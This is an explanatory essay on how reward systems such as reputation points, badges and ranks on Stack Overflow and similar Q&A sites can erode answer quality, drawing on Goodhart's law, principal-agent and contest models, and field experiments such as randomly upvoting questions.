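# How Rewarding More Answers Can Erode Quality on Community Question-and-Answer Sites

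## How volunteer sites judge answers, and what Goodhart's law predicts

A community question-and-answer site is a public website where users post questions and other users, mostly unpaid, answer them and rate the answers. Stack Overflow, which Jeff Atwood and Joel Spolsky launched for computer programmers in September 2008, is one of the largest. Quora and the Chinese-language site Zhihu take questions on almost any subject. These sites keep old questions online, so an answer continues to help or mislead people who find it through a search engine years later.

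Those later readers rarely test an answer before trusting it. They look at its votes, whether the asker accepted it, the author's reputation score and how polished the writing is. These are quality signals, meaning anything a reader uses to judge an answer without checking it. The sites also use some of these signals as rewards. Goodhart's law, which began as a remark about British monetary policy in the 1970s, is the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people use it as a target. If it holds here, rewarding users for votes or for how much they post should make votes a worse guide to quality. Language models add to the worry because they make answers so easy to produce. Meanwhile, volunteers are contributing less. Wachs, Röseler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Good Question!* that the decline on Stack Overflow began before generative AI and sped up after the release of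 ChatGPT in late 2022. How much of the decline is due to bad incentives is a separate question.

### One question, from posting to archive

Jon Skeet, a regular contributor to Stack Overflow, once made up a typical weak question for a blog post about the site. In it, a user complains that a random-number generator keeps returning the same numbers and asks if it is broken. If somebody really posted this, they would tag it with the programming language so that people who know the language could find it, and it would join the feed of new questions. Wachs and colleagues counted roughly 3,600 new questions a day in the second half of 2022.

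An experienced reader can guess at once that the program probably creates several generators in quick succession, and that they all start from the same value because each takes it from the system clock. The reader could say so right away, but Skeet would rather see the code first because the asker and the answerer have different goals. The asker wants to get unstuck quickly, while the answerer, in Skeet's account, wants every post to be of lasting use to the site, and a question without code helps one person at best.

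Suppose the asker adds the code and three answers arrive. Other users vote each one up or down, and the net count appears beside it. Spolsky explained on launch day, in Joel on Software's *Stack Overflow Launches*, that answers are sorted by votes, never by date. This breaks up conversations, because a reply soon gets separated from the post it answers. Spolsky wanted people to edit their posts instead.

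The asker can also accept one answer, which marks it with a green tick. In the launch design, the accepted answer appeared above all the others, regardless of votes. *Quality-aware skill translation models for expert finding on StackOverflow* (2019) quotes an explanation that the tick only means the answer worked for the asker personally. Some askers never come back to accept an answer, and others don't move the tick when a better answer appears. So the accepted answer may not have the highest score. Stack Overflow awards its Populist badge to the author of a question's top-scoring answer when it has more than double the score of an accepted answer that scores above 10. According to Stack Overflow (2026), 21 people earned the badge in February 2026.

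Users can then edit the answer for years. Those with 2,000 reputation points can edit any post directly, while others suggest changes that reviewers approve or reject. *RAG-Reflect* (2026) describes how the site keeps every version and records who made each change and when. Spolsky hoped a page would remain the standard reference on its one narrow problem for twenty years, with readers fixing bugs in the answers as they found them.

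Many questions never get that far. Spolsky planned for each question to appear on the site only once, with duplicates redirecting to the original, and the random-number question is almost certainly a duplicate. Skeet would close it as a duplicate after seeing the code, though he concedes that an asker who has just spent ten minutes improving the question will feel cheated. Users may then delete it. When Wachs and colleagues went back to the questions they had sampled in 2022, about 21% had been deleted, and unanswered questions were more likely to be deleted. In the past, users also closed questions that asked for opinions or had no single right answer. Stack Overflow (2025) acknowledged this practice and planned to relax it, and in February 2026 the company opened a trial of such questions to everyone.

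### What it costs to check an answer

In his launch post, Spolsky complains about earlier forums, where a programmer searching for a problem finds hundreds of replies, a quarter of them spam, with one decent answer somewhere in the middle that contains a devastating security bug. A reader can run the code and see within a minute that it works, but finding the bug takes knowledge of security, and a reader who had that knowledge might not have needed the answer.

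Readers, voters and moderators need time to find out whether an answer is right. Moderators are volunteers, often elected, who remove posts and enforce a site's rules. Votes let people share the work of checking. If a few competent people test an answer and vote on what they find, thousands of later readers can skip the test. But this only works if the voters have checked, and the count beside a post looks the same whether they ran the code or just liked the formatting. Voters also earn no points for an upvote, since those go to the author.

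### The points and what they unlock

Reputation is a public score that a user earns mainly from votes on posts. On Stack Overflow, the author of an answer gains 10 points for each upvote and 15 if the answer is accepted. *Awareness and Experience of Developers to Outdated and License-Violating Code* (2018) gives the same figures. The author loses 2 points for each downvote. The person who casts it also loses 1 point, so, as Spolsky put it in Joel on Software's *A Dusting of Gamification*, "you better really mean it". The author's penalty was deliberately small because downvotes were mainly meant to warn other readers.

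With these values, one upvote adds as many points as five downvotes remove. An answer with two upvotes and nine downvotes shows a score of −7, which signals to readers that they should avoid it, but its author still gains 2 points.

According to *Reputation and voting*, Stack Internal, the version of the software that the company sells to workplaces, caps the reputation a user can earn from votes at 200 points a day. Acceptances and bounties (reputation that an asker gives up to attract answers) are exempt. Each upvote is worth 10 points, so twenty upvotes reach the cap, even if they all go to one post.

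A question upvote was originally worth 10 points. The company halved that in 2010, and it was still 5 in 2018, but Wachs and colleagues report it as 10 again. Ten points is a lot for newcomers, since the median asker in their sample had 15 points and a single upvote raised that score by two thirds.

Points also buy authority. Meta Stack Exchange, the network's site for discussing its own workings, lists these thresholds for established sites, among others:

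| Reputation | What the user can do |
|---|---|
| 15 | Vote posts up |
| 50 | Comment on anyone's post |
| 125 | Vote posts down |
| 2,000 | Edit any post without review |
| 3,000 | Vote to close or reopen questions |
| 10,000 | Use moderator tools |
| 20,000 | Hold "trusted user" status |

The company has since relaxed the limits on new users, and in 2025 gave them a supply of "free votes" to cast before they reach 15 points. It always meant users with the most points to be powerful. Stack Overflow's *New 10k Rep Tools Now Available* (2009) announced that users with 10,000 points could now see the same lists that staff relied on to monitor the site, such as recently deleted posts and recently closed questions. Its slogan was "We don't run Stack Overflow. You do." Stack Overflow's *Membership Has Its Privileges* (2010) announced automatic congratulations for anyone who crossed a threshold.

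Readers take reputation as evidence about an author, and the software uses it to determine who may edit, close and review other people's work. If the score becomes a less accurate measure of competence, some of the people with these powers will not be competent to judge others' work.

### The law, in two wordings

Goodhart's law comes from *Problems of Monetary Management*, a paper that Charles Goodhart, an adviser at the Bank of England, wrote for the Reserve Bank of Australia in 1975 (reprinted as Goodhart, 1984). The British monetary authorities had adopted a new approach to managing money in 1971, and Goodhart described running it as "troublesome and at times unhappy". He wrote that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once somebody puts pressure on it "for control purposes".

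In the monetary case, financial institutions can easily devise new kinds of asset, as McIntyre (2000) notes, so a rule that applies to one kind pushes business into another, and the old statistic stops describing the economy. Steele (1999), in *What is Goodhart's Law?*, argues that the original regularity may have been real but depended on the institutions in force when the data were collected. Similarly, if highly voted answers were good answers in 2009, that depended on the site's voters and rules at the time.

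The more famous wording comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's *‘Improving ratings’* (1997), which discusses the audit of British universities and builds on work by Keith Hoskin: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." This is a stronger claim than the original, since Goodhart wrote only that a regularity *tends* to collapse. Goodhart has since said, in an interview in Radix UK's *Big data*, that the original was a throwaway line in a speech. Neither version specifies how fast a measure decays or how much pressure it takes, so predicting what will happen on a particular site requires something more detailed.

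### Four ways for a measure to fail

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, imagine a regulator who cares about a goal, G, but can see only a measure, M, and so keeps whatever scores above a cutoff on M. On a question-and-answer site, the regulator is the site, G is the quality of answers, and M is the vote count or the reputation score. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four ways the link between M and G can break.

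Regressional failure happens when M equals G plus noise. An answer's votes reflect both its quality and luck, such as how many people hit the same problem that month, so picking the top-voted answers means picking partly for luck. In the simplest case, where quality and luck both follow bell curves and vary equally, an answer with 40 more votes than average is probably only about 20 votes' worth better than average. The ranking is still useful, but less than it looks, and every imperfect measure has this problem. *Embedded Agency* (2019) rates regressional failure the easiest variant to beat, because anyone who knows how noisy the measure is can adjust for it.

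Extremal failure is harder to predict. M may track G well over the ordinary range but badly at the far end, where something different produces the high scores. Most users build reputation slowly, over many posts, so their scores probably reflect some skill. The IEEE Computer Society describes an asker with a huge number of upvotes who may be an expert, or may merely have been good at "pinpointing a vexing problem" that many other developers were about to meet. The researchers who gave that example suggest a score like academia's h-index, which is the largest number h for which a person has h works with at least h citations each. One very popular post would barely raise such a score.

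Causal failure happens when people act on a correlation without knowing what produces it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), which concerns AI models that score other models' answers, gives an example that also applies here. Long answers may tend to be better because informative answers are both long and good. If a site rewards length, people will write longer answers that are no more informative. In his launch post, Spolsky advised anyone who wanted easy reputation to write longer answers honestly, by finding a question with several incomplete answers and combining them into one long, complete one. The added information makes that answer longer, but a site that counts words can't distinguish it from a padded one.

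Adversarial failure requires someone with their own goals. The standard example on Stack Overflow is the voting ring, in which one user asks questions, friends answer them, and they all upvote each other to earn reputation points. *Reputation Gaming in Stack Overflow* (Mazloomzadeh, Uddin and colleagues, 2021) found that voting rings were the most frequently reported kind of reputation fraud in the forum posts it analysed. Manheim and Garrabrant would class this as a "cobra effect", after the (possibly apocryphal) story that colonial officials in India paid for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect the money.

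The regressional and extremal kinds of Goodhart's law would appear even if nobody cheated, so long as people ranked answers by votes. Catching fraudsters therefore can't make votes a perfect signal of quality.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of the law, in which pushing the measure too far is useless for the goal, from a strong form, in which it does harm. They prove that the form depends on how often the measure and the goal differ by a huge amount. When huge gaps are common enough (a "long tail"), pushing the measure can make the goal worse. The case of the asker with an enormous number of upvotes suggests that reputation could have such a tail, but one case is not enough to show that it does.

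Manheim and Garrabrant stress that the amount of pressure matters too. In the gamification post, Spolsky calls points "a very weak force" that can do little more than nudge people in what they already want to do. If Spolsky is right, Goodhart effects on Stack Overflow should be mild. But members of voting rings evidently thought the points were worth some trouble, and Mazloomzadeh and colleagues list the hope of recognition from employers among contributors' motives.

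### Whose target?

A contributor to a site may want reputation, while the company that owns it wants some mixture of posts, traffic and revenue. People who complain that a site "rewards quantity" often confuse these two targets. Contributors can distort the quality signals through what they post, and the company can distort them by changing the rules for everyone.

For contributors, reputation comes close to being a volume target, which is a goal or reward that rises with the number of posts, whatever their quality. It isn't quite one, because a post that nobody votes for earns nothing. But points add up across posts and downvotes subtract little, so a long run of mediocre contributions can build a respectable total. Stack Overflow reported in *Important Reputation Rule Changes* (2010) that a few users had asked hundreds or even thousands of questions and accumulated sizeable scores from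 a few upvotes on each. The company cut the question upvote from 10 points to 5, partly to discourage people from asking questions just to earn points.

The owners of such sites do not always want more posts. In 2010 Stack Overflow gave up some questions to favour answers. Its recent statements seem to favour more posts. Stack Overflow's *Community Products roadmap update, November 2025* (2025) lists letting new users contribute immediately among the quarter's priorities, and the company has defended free votes as a good way to bring newcomers back. These statements are consistent with chasing activity figures, but also with trying to repair a site that many people found unfriendly.

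A company's revenue and the number of posts on its site can also move in different directions. Slashdot's *Stack Overflow* (2026) reported an October 2026 statement by a senior vice president, who argued that forecasts of Stack Overflow's demise confuse a change in how people reach knowledge with the disappearance of the knowledge and the company behind it. Whether or not that argument is right, a business that can do well while activity on its public site falls has less reason to reward volume.

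Whether a site has a volume target therefore has to be established separately for each site. The evidence would need to include a rule that rewards each post or a company goal based on the number of posts, and some sign that people post differently because of it. The rules vary enough that a result from one site may not apply to another. According to Microsoft's *Reputation points*, an upvote on Microsoft's own question-and-answer site is worth 5 points and acceptance by the asker is worth 75. Acceptance is therefore worth fifteen upvotes there, compared with one and a half on Stack Overflow. Microsoft also takes back the points earned by any deleted post, plus another 10.

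## Why a reward for every answer lowers the effort put into each one

A question-and-answer site can count a user's posts automatically, but somebody has to spend time judging their quality. Employers also find it easier to measure how much their staff produce than how good it is. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, wanted to explain why so many firms pay a fixed wage when they could pay for results. The standard theory treated a job as a single task, so more pay for results should bring more work. Holmstrom and Milgrom reached a different conclusion by giving the worker several tasks that draw on the same time and attention.

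### Paying for what an employer can measure

One of their examples is a factory that pays piece rates, meaning a set sum per item. If the items are easy to count but their quality is hard to judge, workers may produce more items at the expense of quality. This can happen even if the workers aren't lazy or dishonest, because taking the time to finish one item properly leaves less time for the next, which reduces their pay under a piece rate.

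Their analysis of teachers puts this into a formula. Suppose a school can test basic skills but has no way to test higher-order thinking. The best bonus for test scores then has the same sign as

B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂ / C₂₂)

Here B₁ and B₂ are what the school gains from a little more effort on basic skills and on thinking. C₁₂ is how much extra effort on one makes the other more of a burden, and C₂₂ is how fast the burden of teaching thinking grows as the teacher does more of it. If the two kinds of teaching compete strongly and the untested kind matters a lot, the expression is negative, and the school would do best to penalise high scores even though it wants its pupils to have basic skills. But a teacher who can lower the scores without any burden to themselves would do so to escape the penalty, and then the school may do best to offer no bonus.

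In a stronger result, a homeowner can measure whether a builder finishes on time but not how carefully the builder handles details, and the job is worthless without that care. Any bonus for punctuality makes the builder attend only to punctuality. With a fixed payment, the builder doesn't mind how time is divided between the two and will follow the homeowner's wishes, so a fixed payment is best. This result assumes that people enjoy working up to a point and will do some work without extra pay. Economists don't usually assume this, but it seems a fair description of volunteers.

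The result also depends on how well the employer measures quality. Holmstrom and Milgrom observe that factories that use piece rates often monitor quality carefully too. A question-and-answer site falls between careful monitoring and none, because votes are a noisy measure of quality. The site also cannot pay a wage or tell volunteers how to divide their time. A small model that rewards both quantity and quality shows what to expect.

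### An hour of answering

Suppose a contributor has an hour to spend and wants points. Each answer takes f minutes of looking for a suitable question and t minutes of writing. Quality runs from 0 to 1 and depends on the writing time:

q(t) = 1 − exp(−t/10)

The early minutes do the most good. Five minutes of writing produces an answer of quality 0.39, ten minutes 0.63 and twenty minutes 0.86.

An answer earns a + bq points, where a is what any plausible answer earns and b is how strongly the points depend on quality. The contributor chooses t to get the most points per minute, which means maximising (a + bq)/(t + f). Setting the derivative to zero gives

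q′(t)(t + f) = q(t) + a/b

where q′(t) is the quality that one more minute would add. In other words, the contributor should stop writing once another minute on this answer would earn less than an average minute of the whole hour.

Readers gain vq from an answer and pay a checking cost, c, however good the answer turns out to be. From their point of view the best plan maximises (vq − c)/(t + f), which gives

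q′(t)(t + f) = q(t) − c/v

The two conditions differ only in the last term. Because writing has diminishing returns, q′(t)(t + f) − q(t) falls as t rises, so a larger last term means a shorter writing time. The contributor's last term is zero when a is zero and positive when a is positive, while the readers' is negative if checking takes any effort. So even when a is zero, the contributor spends less time writing each answer than is best for readers, because someone else does the checking.

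Suppose, for illustration, that f = 2, a = 2, b = v = 20 and c = 4. These numbers don't come from any site's data. On Stack Overflow, an upvote is worth 10 points, so a = 2 would mean that one answer in five gets a careless upvote, and b = 20 would mean that a perfect answer earns two more upvotes on merit.

The contributor spends about 3.3 minutes on each answer and writes about 11.3 an hour, each with a quality of 0.28. This earns about 86 points, and readers gain about 18 after subtracting what they lose to checking the answers. Under the readers' best plan, the contributor would spend 10.2 minutes on each answer and write about 4.9 an hour, each with a quality of 0.64, and readers would gain about 43. But that plan would earn the contributor only about 73 points, so the site gives almost a fifth more points for work that benefits readers less than half as much.

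Changing the flat reward, with everything else the same, gives this:

| Flat reward per answer (a) | Minutes writing each answer | Answers per hour | Quality | Readers' net gain per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 10.2 | 4.9 | 0.64 | 43 |
| 0 | 5.7 | 7.8 | 0.44 | 37 |
| 2 | 3.3 | 11.3 | 0.28 | 18 |
| 3 | 1.9 | 15.4 | 0.17 | −9 |
| 5 | 0 | 30 | 0 | −120 |

Removing the flat reward, a, closes most of the gap, from 18 to 37 out of a possible 43. Raising it quickly makes things worse. Once a passes about 2.8, the typical answer is worth less than the trouble of checking it. Once a passes 4, which would take careless upvotes on two answers in five, the contributor does best by putting no effort into writing and posting something every two minutes.

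Contributors can put more effort into each answer when questions take longer to find. If the search time rose from two minutes to ten, with a still at 2, the contributor would spend about ten minutes on each answer, because a hasty answer would no longer lead quickly to the next reward. Readers would gain about 26 an hour instead of 18, even though the contributor would spend half the hour searching. A site that makes answering more convenient but leaves a bad reward in place can therefore end up with worse answers. This isn't a good reason to hide questions, since with the right reward a quick search is better for everyone.

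### A charge for posting

The contributor's condition matches the readers' when a/b = −c/v, so the ideal flat reward is a = −bc/v, which is −4 with the numbers above. Authors would lose 4 points for each answer they posted, and would earn them back, and more, only by writing something good. The deduction makes authors take into account the effort of checking their answers. It corresponds to the negative bonus in the teaching example, with posting as the easily measured task.

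One objection is that the charge cuts the contributor's points from 86 an hour to 43. In the model, the contributor still stays for the full hour, but a real volunteer might leave, and readers would then get no answers from that person. The site could make up the lost points by doubling everything, with b = 40 and a charge of 8. Only the ratio of a to b affects the writing time, so the contributor would spend just as long on each answer as under the smaller charge and get about 86 points an hour again. Doubling wouldn't help newcomers, who have no points to cover the charge.

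Downvotes are a poor substitute for deducting points for every answer. A downvote on Stack Overflow takes 2 points from the author, so turning a flat reward of 2 points per answer into a deduction of 4 would take an average of three downvotes on every answer, including the good ones. Microsoft deducts 10 points for a deleted post, but this affects only posts bad enough for someone to remove.

### What the model leaves out

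The contributor in the model cares only about points. *Designing incentives for online question-and-answer forums* (Jain, Chen and Parkes, 2014) cites a survey of 26 users of Naver Knowledge-iN, a large South Korean site, whose motives included altruism and learning as well as points. Both of these other motives would lengthen the answers. A person who answers questions in order to learn benefits from the writing time itself. If an altruistic contributor values the readers' net gain as much as the points, unit for unit, the writing time rises from 3.3 minutes to about 6.9, and readers gain about 40 an hour, close to the maximum, even with the flat reward of 2. The damage in the model therefore depends heavily on how selfish the contributors are, and a site full of people who like helping could probably tolerate a badly designed reward for years.

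Answer quality would be in more danger if the reward changed who took part or why they did it. Qiao, Lee and colleagues (2021) warn in *Mitigating the Adverse Effect of Monetary Incentives on Voluntary Contributions Online* that small payments can dampen people's own motivation and lower quality. *Knowledge Market Design*, a field experiment at Google Answers, found that higher prices brought longer answers but not better ones.

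Voters could also be stricter than the model allows. Suppose they gave nothing to any answer below quality 0.64 and the same reward to every answer above it. The contributor would then spend 10.2 minutes on each answer, exactly the time that is best for readers, without any charge for posting. A flat reward is harmless if only good answers get it, but a does harm in the model because any plausible answer gets it. Voters that strict would have to check every answer properly, and on Stack Overflow they earn no points for doing so.

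### When answers compete

The example of an hour spent answering also leaves out other people's answers to the same question. Game theorists have studied this competition in models where several people may answer a question and the site rewards them according to how their answers compare. Each person weighs the expected reward against the effort of answering, given what the others are likely to do. The models give different results on whether extra answerers help, mostly because they make different assumptions about what answerers choose and which answers matter.

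*Implementing Optimal Outcomes in Social Computing* (Ghosh and Hummel, 2012) starts with questions where expertise counts for more than effort, such as health questions. People differ in ability, an answer takes everyone the same trouble to write, and the only choice is whether to write one. The best answer earns a high reward and every other answer earns a lower one. In equilibrium, people answer if their ability is above a threshold. The reward for losing answers has much the same effect here as *a* did above. If it exceeds the trouble of writing by more than a person could earn from rating other people's answers, everybody answers, including people who know they will lose. On a site that doesn't reward rating, everybody answers as long as the losing reward covers the trouble of writing.

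In Ghosh and Hummel's model, a site may be better off with two answers than three, even when the third is good, because readers have to search through them. In either case, some pair of rewards will set the threshold at the best level for the site, as long as better answers benefit it more. When more people might answer, each person's chance of winning falls, so the rewards must rise to hold the threshold steady. If a community shrinks and the rewards stay the same, less able people will find it worthwhile to answer.

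When effort matters too, no choice of the two rewards produces the site's ideal outcome if the site ranks answers perfectly, but some noise in the ranking can make that outcome possible again. This is probably because the weakest person who enters a perfectly ranked contest will lose to anyone else who enters, so a little extra effort gains that person nothing. With a noisy ranking, the extra effort gives them some chance of winning. Noise in the votes, which the previous section treated as a defect, may therefore keep weaker contributors trying.

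Ghosh and McAfee (2012), in *Crowdsourcing with Endogenous Entry*, make the opposite simplification by assuming that everyone has the same ability and chooses whether to answer and how much effort to make. Even the worst answer takes some effort, because its author has to read and understand the question. They also assume that the site observes quality perfectly and rewards answers by rank. In equilibrium, people vary their effort at random, because if they all settled on the same quality, any one of them could take the top reward with slightly more effort.

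The site's best policy then depends on the kind of reward. If people write for attention, the site can't move readers from the second answer to the first, because those who read the second have mostly read the first already. Hiding weaker answers just makes contributing less rewarding. Ghosh and McAfee find that when a minimal answer takes little effort to write, the site should show every answer except the poorest. Points, however, can be moved from one rank to another. If the site wants the best possible top answer, it should give all the points to the winner. Under fairly mild conditions, it does better still by charging everyone a small entry fee and adding the fees to the prize. The fee keeps some people out, but those who enter try harder, and their extra effort improves the top answer more than having fewer entrants worsens it.

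That is a second, independent argument for a charge on posting. The charge in the hour of answering makes up for the checking readers have to do, but Ghosh and McAfee leave checking out of their model and still find that free entry attracts too many people.

Their results for average quality are mixed. If cost rises linearly with quality, a small fee also raises the average. If cost rises exponentially, a fee helps when the total reward is small, but the site should pay people to enter when the reward is large. However, they count everyone who stays away as an answer of quality zero. Their average is therefore total quality divided by the number of people who could have answered, and even a poor extra answer can raise it.

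Whether a site should care about the best answer or the average one depends on how well it ranks them. If the votes are accurate, a reader can open the top answer and ignore the rest, so many weak answers do little harm. But when votes are unreliable, the reader has to check several answers and wastes time on the weak ones. The contest models mostly assume that votes are accurate. Ghosh points out in *Social Computing and User-generated Content*, a survey of this work, that raters are often competing contributors with their own reasons for voting as they do, and identifies this as a problem for later models.

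Entry lowers quality most clearly when more and more people share a fixed reward. *Entry Barriers in Content Markets* (Zhu, Xie and Cheung, 2025) shows that if n identical contributors share a total reward of 1, each can expect at most 1/n, and nobody will keep putting in effort worth more than that. Average quality therefore approaches zero as n grows. In practice the decline may stop early. If only the top few places earn anything, existing contributors compete so hard that a newcomer of equal ability expects to lose by entering, and stays out. If the site instead shares the reward in proportion to quality, the people who enter are those who can produce something slightly better than nothing with the least effort, which matters a good deal once a language model can draft an answer in seconds.

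Zhu and colleagues also give an example of an entry fee that goes back into the prizes. Three contributors compete, and at first the top two split the reward equally. Charging each contributor half the total reward, and paying most of that money back to the winner, turns this into a winner-take-all contest. The expected quality of the best answer rises from 0.45 to 0.6. Average quality is one third in both cases, so the improvement comes entirely from spreading the same effort less evenly. In a simulation with 30 contributors of differing ability and a proportional reward, every increase in the fee lowered total quality. Measures that gave more weight to the best work rose at first, then fell once the fee drove out too many people. The model is meant for short-lived content such as news and sports highlights, where contributors compete afresh every few days, so it may fit an archive of old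 answers less well.

A growing audience can raise the quality of answers, even though a growing crowd of contributors can lower it. In *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Rank-Order Mechanisms for User-Generated Content*, Ghosh and Hummel (2014) study people who want attention on a page that sorts contributions by rating, as Stack Overflow does. In their model, as the available attention grows without limit, even the worst contribution in equilibrium approaches the best possible quality. Sorting by rating also draws better work than sharing attention in proportion to ratings, because under sorting a slightly better answer can win a much larger share of readers. Both results depend on ratings that follow quality. If attention is unrelated to quality, Ghosh expects people who want exposure to flood the site with poor content.

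Jain and colleagues leave the effort of answering out of their model. Each person has one useful piece of information, chooses only when to post it, and can build on earlier answers. The asker closes the question once an answer is good enough and gives a point to the best one. Because each additional answerer always adds something, the model rules out a flood of bad answers, but people may delay posting.

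Whether people delay answering depends on how their information combines. Suppose three people each have a piece of information, and the total value grows from 1 to 3 to 6 as they post. Each piece makes the next more useful, as with tips for planning a day in Boston. The asker's standard is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 6. If everyone waits until the last moment, each has a one in three chance of winning the point. Someone who posts first and alone wins only if a value of 1 satisfies the asker, a one in six chance, so everyone waits. If the total instead grows from 3 to 5 to 6, as it might with suggestions for where to have lunch, posting first wins half the time, so everyone answers at once. Jain and colleagues found that rules that share the points among several people removed the delay for some questions of the first kind. They also proved that no rule can guarantee prompt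 answers to both kinds of question if it meets three reasonable conditions, one of which is treating all users alike.

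## What points, badges and payments do to the number and quality of answers

In Jain and colleagues' model, people sometimes hold back an answer until others have posted. Stack Overflow users complain of the opposite problem, a race to post first that they call "the fastest gun in the West".

### The race to answer first

Users race to answer because earlier answers can reach more readers. Jiang (2024), in *Encouraging Online Knowledge Contributions*, describes a front page that puts the most recently active questions at the top, so a new question is easiest to notice in its first minutes. Suppose thirty people read it in the first half hour, one a minute. An answer posted after five minutes can still get votes from twenty-five of them, while one posted after twenty minutes can get votes from ten. If quality rises with writing time as in the earlier example of an hour spent answering, the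 slower answer is about 2.2 times as good but reaches two-fifths as many readers. If votes are proportional to quality, the quick answer collects more, and its author has fifteen extra minutes for other questions.

Real contests are less lopsided because a new answer sends the question back to the top of the page, and people who arrive from search engines keep voting for years. An author can also post a short answer early and improve it by editing, which reaches early readers without leaving a poor answer in the archive.

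*One Size Does Not Fit All* (2020) discusses a study by Bosu and colleagues, which found that answering promptly and being the first to answer both helped Stack Overflow users build reputation quickly. In *Design lessons from the fastest Q&A site in the west* (2011), Mamykina and colleagues put the median wait for an answer at 11 minutes, which askers presumably like. Neither finding settles whether rushing makes answers worse. That would require comparing rushed answers with similar ones written without time pressure.

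A site can also end the race to answer first by reserving a question for one person. Google Answers, a paid service that ran from 2002 to 2006, let an answerer lock a question. According to *Knowledge Market Design*, nobody else could then answer it for four hours, or eight if the asker was paying $100 or more.

### Badges

A badge is a public mark of achievement on a user's profile, and the most popular kind goes to anyone who has done something a fixed number of times. In *Steering User Behavior with Badges*, Anderson, Huttenlocher and colleagues (2013) asked whether people change their behavior to earn badges.

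In one model of badges, each user has a preferred mix of activities, including a "life-action" that stands for everything away from the site. The user can choose a different mix, but incurs a penalty equal to the squared distance between the two mixes. Earning a badge brings a benefit. After every action there is a fixed chance that the user leaves for good, so a badge many actions away is worth less than one that is nearly earned.

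With just two activities, answering and everything else, the best choice for someone who is k answers short of a badge works out as

x − p = θ(Uₖ₋₁ − Uₖ) / 4

Here p is the share of actions that the user would normally spend on answering, x is the share the user chooses, θ is the chance of staying after each action, and Uₖ is the future gain the user expects when k answers short. The user shifts towards answering in proportion to the benefit of getting one answer closer.

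Suppose answering normally makes up 10% of a user's actions, the chance of leaving is 5%, and the badge is worth 4 on the same scale as the cost. The user then spends 12% of actions on answering when ten answers short of the badge, 19% when five short, and 30% when one short. The share returns to 10% once the user earns the badge.

Anderson and colleagues found this pattern in the records of several million Stack Overflow users. People did more of the rewarded activity as they neared a badge, most strongly just before they reached it, and some badges had much more effect than others. People made the extra effort partly by doing less of other activities on the site and partly by spending more time there. Since a badge stops motivating people once they have it, badges work best under the model when they are surprisingly hard to reach, and several spread far apart work better than one big prize.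 These results concern the amount and mix of activity, not the quality of answers, and a user can earn a badge for thirty answers by rushing out thirty weak ones.

Later researchers have questioned how many people respond to badges. *Determining Impact of Social Media Badges* (2017) describes one user who edited faster when Stack Overflow introduced a badge for editing and slowed down after earning it, but notes that nobody can observe what that user would have done without the badge.

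Users who ignore badges can also look as if they are chasing them. One such user might write nine answers in a busy week and one in a quiet week, with the two kinds of week equally common and in random order. Busy weeks then contain 90% of the user's answers, so the answer that earns a badge has a 90% chance of falling in one. The week of the badge therefore contains 8.2 answers on average, compared with 5 in an ordinary week. If a researcher lines up the records of thousands of such users by the week each earned a badge, average activity will peak in that week and then fall.

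Hoernle, Kehne and colleagues (2020), in *The Phantom Steering Effect in Q&A Websites*, fitted a new statistical model to the activity of thousands of Stack Overflow users and concluded that badges steer fewer people than earlier work had suggested. *One Size Does Not Fit All* also found that the effect of badges depends on the type of user.

Wen and Jie (2023), in *Contemporaneous effects of gamified reward specificity on knowledge contribution*, checked whether users posted within 24 hours of receiving a badge, using 3.26 million badges awarded to 1.44 million users in 2019. Answering peaked in the first day after a badge for answers and then declined. Compared with general badges for taking part, badges for answers were followed by more answering, and badges for questions by more asking. However, users who have just earned a badge for answers have often been answering recently, so part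 of this may be the busy-week effect again. Users posted an answer within a day of only about 3.6% of all the awards, and Wen and Jie did not measure how good those answers were.

There is little evidence on quality. Zolduoarrati, Licorish and Stanger (2025), in *Predictive Analytics for Collaborators' Answers, Code Quality, and Dropout on Stack Overflow*, summarise a 2020 study by Wang, Chen and colleagues, which found that badges mainly increase how much and how often people contribute. Zolduoarrati and colleagues interpret this as suggesting that users aim to collect badges and pay less attention to quality. The finding is only weak evidence for that interpretation, because contributions could increase by the same amount without any change in quality.

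### Ranks

Many sites also have ranks, which users climb by earning points. Goes, Guo and Lin (2016), in *Do Incentive Hierarchies Induce User Effort?*, followed users of a large question-and-answer site as they rose through the ranks. Contributions increased before a promotion and dropped significantly after it, and the effects were smaller at higher ranks. Ranks therefore seem to motivate users only temporarily, and less with each promotion.

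It is hard to measure how close a user is to promotion because points arrive some time after the work. A user who is 20 points short may have several answers still waiting to be evaluated, and so can ease off before the score reaches the threshold. The online companion to *Do Incentive Hierarchies Induce User Effort?* explains that the main analysis counts these expected points as well as points already received. If users looked only at their current score, their effort should keep rising until the promotion.

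The findings concern how much people contributed, and they come from comparing users before and after an event that their own activity brought about. Users are more likely to earn a promotion or a badge when they are especially active. Rewards have to be given at random to separate their effect from that of the activity that normally earns them.

### Upvotes at random: questions

Wachs and colleagues randomly upvoted new questions on Stack Overflow. For 121 days in the summer and autumn of 2022, their script scanned the site's new questions four times a day, picking 80 at random to receive upvotes and 200 more for comparison. All 80 got an upvote within six hours of posting, and half of them got a second one two hours later. Users could not tell these votes from ordinary ones. The team collected data on 22,856 users, with one question each. Some months afterwards, they deleted the voting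 accounts, which removed the votes.

Over the next four weeks, 18.4% of users who had received one or two experimental upvotes answered somebody else's question, compared with 16.3% of the comparison group. This difference is the 12.9% increase that Wachs and colleagues report. It measures how many people answered at all, not how many answers each person wrote. The share who asked another question rose less, from 27.1% to 28.8%. After twelve weeks, the effect on asking had almost disappeared, while answering was still up by 6.4%.

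A second upvote had no detectable effect beyond the first. But the experiment had only a 10% to 30% chance of detecting a difference of the size it observed, so a second upvote could still have a small benefit.

An upvote on someone's question makes them more likely to answer other people's questions, partly because it makes their own question more visible and so more likely to be answered. Among users whose questions had no answer at the start, an upvote raised the chance of getting one by 7.9 percentage points and the chance that they would later answer someone else by 2.3 points. If getting an answer were the whole explanation, it would have to make people 2.3/7.9, or about 29 percentage points, more likely to answer others. In the comparison group, people who got an answer were only about 19 points more likely to do so. Getting an answer can therefore account for up to about two-thirds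 of the effect on answering. For the effect on asking more questions, the same calculation gives at most a fifth, so the vote itself, or the points and notification that come with it, seems to matter more there.

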